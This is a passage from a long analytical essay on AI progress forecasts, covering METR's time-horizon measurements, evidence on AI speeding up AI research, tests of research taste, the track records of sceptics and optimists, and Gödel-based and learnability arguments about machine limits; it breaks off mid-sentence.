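The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pre-training, and reinforcement learning works differently. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one by fixed rules, for instance by checking the final number. The training algorithm then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. As Stanford HAI points out, this method needs neither human-labelled examples nor a second network to judge the answers.

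Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer before it answers. The model can try several approaches, check its work and throw away what fails. This raises the cost of each use instead of the cost of training, so developers can pay for better performance on a difficult question without building a new model.

These routes help explain why progress sped up when pre-training alone was giving 11% for every tenfold increase, and they may also explain a later slowdown. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it almost a hundredfold without a bigger budget. Once it uses half, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

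### METR's time horizon

The trend that the Pennsylvania researchers doubted comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which amounts to

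P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, k sets how sharply P falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which P is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task times are those of a new hire or freelancer, and someone who knows the project would be quicker.

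The time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months over that period, and more recently it has doubled about every four. By May 2026 the best models' horizons were so long that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown predicted early in 2026 had not yet appeared.

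#### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose a model has a horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about one person's working month, requires about a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. If the starting point is instead a 40-hour horizon, or one working week, in November 2026, about two doublings remain. Models would then reach month-long tasks in the summer of 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in early 2028 with a doubling time of seven months.

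The starting point of the forecast is uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the forecast itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast by about five months at the faster rate.

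Other problems affect the rate itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons for 26 systems and found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked on the chart. Above half an hour, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line again, so this is a weaker objection to recent growth. The long tasks are a bigger worry because most of their times are estimates. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those.

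METR also explains that it doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so it can't tell from the data where the plateau would be. The data therefore don't justify confident claims that a plateau is close, but they don't rule one out either.

### AI that does AI research

All of this assumes that people go on improving AI at the usual pace, but the pace could rise if AI does more of the work. After a long investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that progress on an internal index of capabilities had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate as a doubling of the rate of progress, with a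 range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The finding is worth more than a company's own announcement because it comes from an independent group with unusual access, but readers have to take the key part on trust.

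In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why a doubling in the pace of progress would imply a far greater change in how fast researchers work. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If AI has sped up only the improvement of algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. They would have to improve three times as fast if they had contributed half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they had contributed two-thirds.

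Algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With compute unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. With a tenfold speed-up, each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. If the speed-up compounds, with better models speeding up work on still better ones, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

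Cotra's result depends heavily on the square root in the formula, which makes labour and compute fairly good substitutes, so that enough clever thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the simplified version of Demirer and colleagues' model of software, by contrast, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%. If labour and compute combined in the same way in AI research, AI labour could never have doubled the pace. So if METR is right to attribute the speed-up to AI, the bottleneck has been looser in AI research, at least so far. Whether it will tighten is an open question, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

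### TasteVal

There is public evidence on how well models choose experiments, which is one part of the question. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, and so can make more progress with limited compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set out to measure this "experimental taste" separately from coding ability.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the solutions. The model being tested, called the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts,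 at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits but without AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the expert took 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

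Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, ignoring how quickly each side reached them, and found much slower growth, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. The two results are compatible, because a model can reach the expert's score sooner and sooner without ending up much above it. For forecasting, the first result matters if AI research mostly requires making known kinds of improvement faster, and the second matters more if it requires results that people wouldn't reach at all.

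The study also had another model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas. It found none with a component missing from the existing literature, and most combined or tuned published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their results may overstate the models' abilities because every task has a clear score that arrives quickly. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. The models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, which the best human experts did from the start. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date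 for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

More thinking time also helped. Making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments raised its multiplier by 38%, about as much as six weeks of progress on the recent trend, and cost 53% more. The confidence interval included no improvement, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the multiplier also rose with each higher reasoning setting.

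### Data, energy and money

The oldest objection to steep scaling is that developers will run out of some input, most obviously text. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is that data should grow with the square root of compute, so a 3,000-fold increase in compute by 2030 calls for about 55 times as much text. Under the formula's C4 fit, a model limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would eliminate only half of its reducible error even if it were infinitely large, because the other half comes from the shortage of data.

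Reinforcement learning loosens the limit set by the supply of human writing, since it needs problems and a way to check answers instead. A program can generate mathematics and coding problems endlessly. Reliable checking then becomes scarce, so the objection about data largely turns into the objection about tasks that nobody can check automatically.

Money is a harder limit. Spending on American data centres is now $840 billion a year. If it doubled annually, it would exceed the entire output of the US economy, roughly $30 trillion a year, in a little over five years. Spending can't grow that much, so growth in compute must slow by the early 2030s unless chips improve much faster than they have or AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate. Electricity could force a slowdown sooner, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

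This objection is sound, but it limits how long compute can keep growing cheaply more than it limits how capable AI can become. After that point, progress would depend on better algorithms, and on whether AI had become good enough at research to keep improving them without much more hardware. Spending data can't show whether that would work. A deflationist who expects it to fail can forecast a plateau in the 2030s, while an extrapolator who expects it to succeed thinks the important events will happen before the money runs out.

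### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether the model succeeded. But it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. METR's November update included some tasks that are similarly hard to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised by the results.

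Several other teams found much the same. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another researcher. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in biology laboratories and asked what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. However, the criteria came from what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative would have lost marks. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to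 pick better questions.

These results are compatible with TasteVal, which gave models the problem and a score to aim at. TasteVal states that it doesn't measure the choice of problems. Models appear to be good at deciding what to try once someone has defined success, but weak at deciding what is worth doing. This weakness is a real gap in the case for steep scaling. The results tell us less about the trend, since most of these tests are new and one round of results can't show how fast models are improving at them. Weak judgement may also slow AI research less than other fields, because lower loss and faster programs are obvious goals that a computer can measure.

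### The gap between tests and work

Even when results can be checked automatically, test tasks are less messy than real work, as METR acknowledges. Its tasks come with clear instructions and don't involve other people. A program can also pass every automatic test and still be something no colleague would accept. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, instead of by automatic checks, the agents did substantially worse.

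Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference from data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied task lengths 33 times those OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times those Google saw. The ratios are approximate because Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their scores on other benchmarks, but only a very large error in the method could remove the gap.

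A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by about 20 months, assuming a doubling every four months, and an extrapolator's dates would need only a modest correction. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If that continued, the doubling time for real work would be longer than the one on METR's chart, and real work would fall further behind forecasts based on the chart each year. Four months of data from one company is a short record, but it measures the quantity being forecast.

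## How each side's predictions have fared

Naam argues that forecasters are right about tests and wrong about work. This can now be checked, because people on both sides have made dated predictions since 2022 and many of the dates have passed. Some of the most famous predictions can't be scored, because they have no deadline or because the two sides would describe the outcome differently. Sam Altman's expectation of AGI during Donald Trump's second term has a date, for example, but there is no agreed test for AGI. Claims that something "could" or "might" happen can't be scored either, because no outcome would refute them.

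### Forecasts by panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity over the coming century. It also asked short-range questions to see whether good forecasters held different views about the long run. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then.

The panel badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The panel had also forecast scores on three written tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in dozens of subjects, and comprehension of long passages. Across all four forecasts, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts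 24.6%. This is closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because a single surprise about language models would have affected all four results.

The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A simple rule that extended existing trends beat the individual forecasters, which gives some support to Hammond's extrapolators. But a rule that assumed no change also beat the forecasters. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

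The institute's later panel, LEAP, made the same mistake with less excuse, because it had seen three years of rapid progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the figure expected for 2030, soon after the survey closed. But a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect expected two correct answers in 2026, and GPT-5.2 got five.

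In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a task models would complete at 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run rate but is slower than the recent one. The same experts gave an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028.

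The year's final figure will be hard to establish because, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Naam estimates from scores on other benchmarks that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. That would be almost eight times the experts' median, though Naam doesn't believe it holds for real work.

#### The forecasts for 2025

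Enthusiasts did better at predicting benchmark results. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey that the website AI Digest advertised on X and in its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents were therefore close to a pure sample of the steep-scaling view. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual results.

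| | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
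| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. This gave them some help in predicting benchmark scores. Even so, the errors on benchmarks were modest and went in both directions.

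The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct one, $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that people commonly assumed would have reached only $19.2 billion. They greatly overestimated public worry. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would not devise truly new threats, and they may have been right. But the rating also rises if a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training, and few of them expected that.

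Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models get more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Revenue is an exception, because customers' spending grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than a group of enthusiasts had predicted.

### Paid freelance work

High benchmark scores are weak evidence that an AI is useful if the tasks are unlike anything customers pay for. Mazeika and colleagues designed the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to meet this objection by using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. An agent has to deliver the finished work, and its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the result at least as good as the human professional's.

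In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who had expected agents to still score about 2.5% a year later was wrong by a factor of 16. This rise is harder for deflationists to dismiss than a mathematics score, because the projects are long and messy and no program can grade them.

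Judges still preferred the freelancer's work on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also start with a client who knows what they want and end with a file to hand over, but much of an employee's job falls outside those limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

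### What deflationists got wrong and right

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made the clearest losing bet. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics and graded it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no model would earn an A on five of six such exams by 2029. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got an A on a newer midterm, and Caplan lost the bet years before its deadline. He was a careful sceptic who tested the system and set terms that could prove him wrong, but he mistook a current weakness for a lasting one.

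Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) is harder to assess because it doesn't specify when progress would stall or at what level of capability. Taken at face value, the title implied little progress over the next few years, but METR's time horizon kept doubling. The essay's complaint about reliability has held up better. Models still make things up, and Narayanan found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy.

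His record on financial predictions is also mixed. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, recalls warning in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and soon afterwards that OpenAI would lose its lead because every company was using similar methods and data. He expected price wars and thin profits. Three years later, prices are lower and several companies compete closely. Marcus says no AI company has been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic, which he attributes to subsidies from Elon Musk. These were good predictions, and he made them when OpenAI's lead looked secure.

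But revenue grew enormously, which no one would have expected of a "dud", and Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he thought possible. On 13 November 2026, with Nvidia's shares down 29% in six months, he wrote that the end might finally be near and that Anthropic's stock market flotation could be in jeopardy. A week later Newsroom America relayed MIT Technology Review's description of the flotation as a blockbuster. Losses and falling shares may yet prove him right about the finances, but they would be weak evidence of what the models can do, because a technology can work even when its investors lose fortunes, as railways did in the 1840s.

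Other sceptics made bolder claims about business and did worse. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the technology writer's statements against company accounts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue rose 22% and Alphabet's 15%, and both grew faster in the first half of 2026. Luu has been critical of technology optimists too, finding in 2022 that well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, had generally been wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning.

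One of Marcus's bets is still open. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, listed ten tasks, including writing a book of Pulitzer quality, producing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was more than 90% sure of winning. Eight of ten is a demanding target, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 are relevant to only a couple of the tasks.

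### Deadlines on the steep-scaling side

Musk has the worst record of the prominent optimists. In April 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any single human would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says he offered to bet a million dollars against this prediction and got no reply. He would have won, since the best agent on record when that date came could do one freelance project in forty to a professional standard. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet the same amount against this prediction and again got no reply.

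Amodei's forecasts are more careful but err in the same direction. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. That spring the heads of Google and Microsoft put the share at their own companies at around 30%, and nothing suggests that the share tripled across the industry by September. Amodei said in October that the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. His forecast fairly described where the most eager users were heading, but it was a poor description of software in general.

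His larger forecast was that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. With 2026 nearly over, it has a year left to come true. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial improvement on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Academics have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only reading images. Software did become very good at that, but radiologists also do other work.

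In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it plausible that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

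Five months later, the error was an underestimate instead. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But by November, the reported horizon was about a working week, at the top of her original range.

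#### The revisions to *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has made predictions that are easier to check than those of any other group on this side. In April 2025, its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median in a forecast with a long tail of late dates, so the two are consistent, but many readers had taken the title as the prediction.

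In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. At the 65% pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Their dates had moved later by the end of 2025 but have since moved earlier again. One milestone they track is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for this milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to reach the milestone, but he cut this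 to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's later investigation at Anthropic that AI has multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. That would put events five months *ahead* of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI and do better. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

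Their own model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. So either something very unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or they have read too much into a report whose best evidence is not public. They think the model was wrong but have not settled why. To their credit, they published this, but it is a reason to treat the new date as tentative, because several of the methods behind it extrapolate from the same few months. Naam's comparison suggests slower progress, since the task lengths in the original scenario were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. Progress is therefore ahead of the scenario, slightly behind it or far behind it, depending on whether one measures the speed of research, test scores or the tasks that staff hand over.

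### Academics who changed their minds

Hinton gave two main reasons for bringing his estimate forward by decades in 2023. Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. He had also come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them all by copying their weights, while people share what they know slowly, through language.

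In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described in The Economist how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter took this as evidence that it did not understand what it was saying. A year later he told an interviewer that he had always thought machines with minds like ours were hundreds of years away, but that he no longer believed this and that the speed of progress terrified him.

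In these cases, and in Caplan's, people changed their minds because they saw a system do something they had thought it couldn't do, not because of a scaling law. That makes them empiricists in Hammond's sense. They are also a poor sample, because famous sceptics make the news when they convert but not when they look again and keep their view. Among LEAP's experts, who answered the same question twice, the average shift was small.

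### What a record on benchmarks is worth

Deflationists have mostly been wrong when they predicted that AI would not soon pass a particular exam, win a medal or reach a test score. They have done better when they doubted that models would become reliable, that AI companies would make easy profits, or that AI would overtake people at everything by some nearby date. People who expect steep progress have been roughly right about test results, though their recent predictions have been too cautious. Their worst errors came when they extrapolated from one task to a whole occupation, or from the most advanced company to everyone else.

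There is little evidence that people with a better record on short-run tests are more reliable about AGI or extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the year about as well as those who expected them sooner. AI Futures Project staff remark that the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that such machines are on track for 2030, the group's median. By the same reasoning, people who expected them later could claim that their own accuracy confirmed the later date.

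Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks track progress towards AGI, which correct forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle.

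A good record on benchmarks justifies distrust of anyone who says AI won't pass a particular test for five years, but the larger claims are better judged by measures closer to them, such as paid work, revenue and the speed of AI research. Over the past two years, most surprises on those measures have been upward. The main exception is Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Several of the boldest predictions fall due at the end of 2027: Musk's, the later of Amodei's two dates, the AI Futures Project's automated researcher, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which they agreed in advance to let a panel of judges decide.

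## Formal arguments that machines have limits

Claims based on what current systems get wrong tend to go out of date. In 2020 Bender and Koller noticed that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. Later that year, GPT-3 could do such sums. A mathematical proof of a limit on machines would be much firmer, because no amount of compute or data could remove that limit.

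*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they are meant to establish. The limit may be that no computer could do what people do, that a computer could but would take impossibly long, or that a suitable program exists but nobody could learn it from a feasible amount of data. The theorems behind the best-known arguments are correct, but whether they limit AI depends on a further premise connecting the mathematics to real machines and people.

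### Gödel's theorem and human insight

The oldest of these arguments uses Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to list everything that follows from them. Gödel showed that if such a system, F, is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, some truths of arithmetic have no proof in F. He constructed one of them, the Gödel sentence G(F), which is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G(F) is false, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore can't prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

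The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed and popularised the argument, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
2. What the machine can prove is then what some formal system F can prove.
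3. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can then establish a truth that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.
6. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is equivalent to the mathematician.

Most philosophers and logicians who have examined the argument reject it, usually at the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can also prove that conditional statement, so the mathematician knows something F cannot prove only if they know that F is consistent. But F has to capture everything the mathematician would ever accept as proved. Nobody has written such a system down, let alone shown that it is consistent, and experts have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent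 years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which machines we are.

Being unable to affirm a truth of this kind may not be a defect. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with a sentence to the effect that Lucas can't consistently assert that same sentence. Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent.

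Penrose's more careful conclusion was that mathematicians don't find out what is true by any method they could know to be sound. They might still use a sound method that they can't know to be sound, or one that is very reliable but not sound. Penrose preferred a third explanation, that the brain relies on physical processes no ordinary computer can reproduce, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the other two.

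People also contradict themselves. Alan Turing thought the obvious way around the theorem was to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be consistent. Lucas's defenders can answer that people correct their mistakes, so we should consider what they would eventually settle on. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's result to systems that can withdraw earlier statements. It reaches a version of Gödel's own conclusion that either the human brain does something no computer can do, or there are truths of arithmetic that even an idealised human reasoner could never prove. The mathematics does not rule out the second possibility, which would give people and machines the same kind of limit.

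The argument also relies on an odd picture of how a machine would do mathematics, in which its output is a consistent list of theorems. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates choosing suitable assumptions from deriving their consequences. Only the derivation follows fixed rules. People choose assumptions informally and fallibly, and a machine could do the same. Language models do mathematics somewhat like this. They propose assumptions, conjectures and proofs, many of them wrong, and can move from one formal system to a stronger one as a person would. Their output isn't a consistent list of theorems. Even if Lucas were right, a machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence could still prove almost everything mathematicians care about.

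### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human thought is a form of computation, which Lucas denied. On that assumption, a program with human-level abilities can exist in principle, but they claim that nobody could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

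They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it, drawn from a probability distribution D. The length of the longest description of a situation, in bits, is *n*. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

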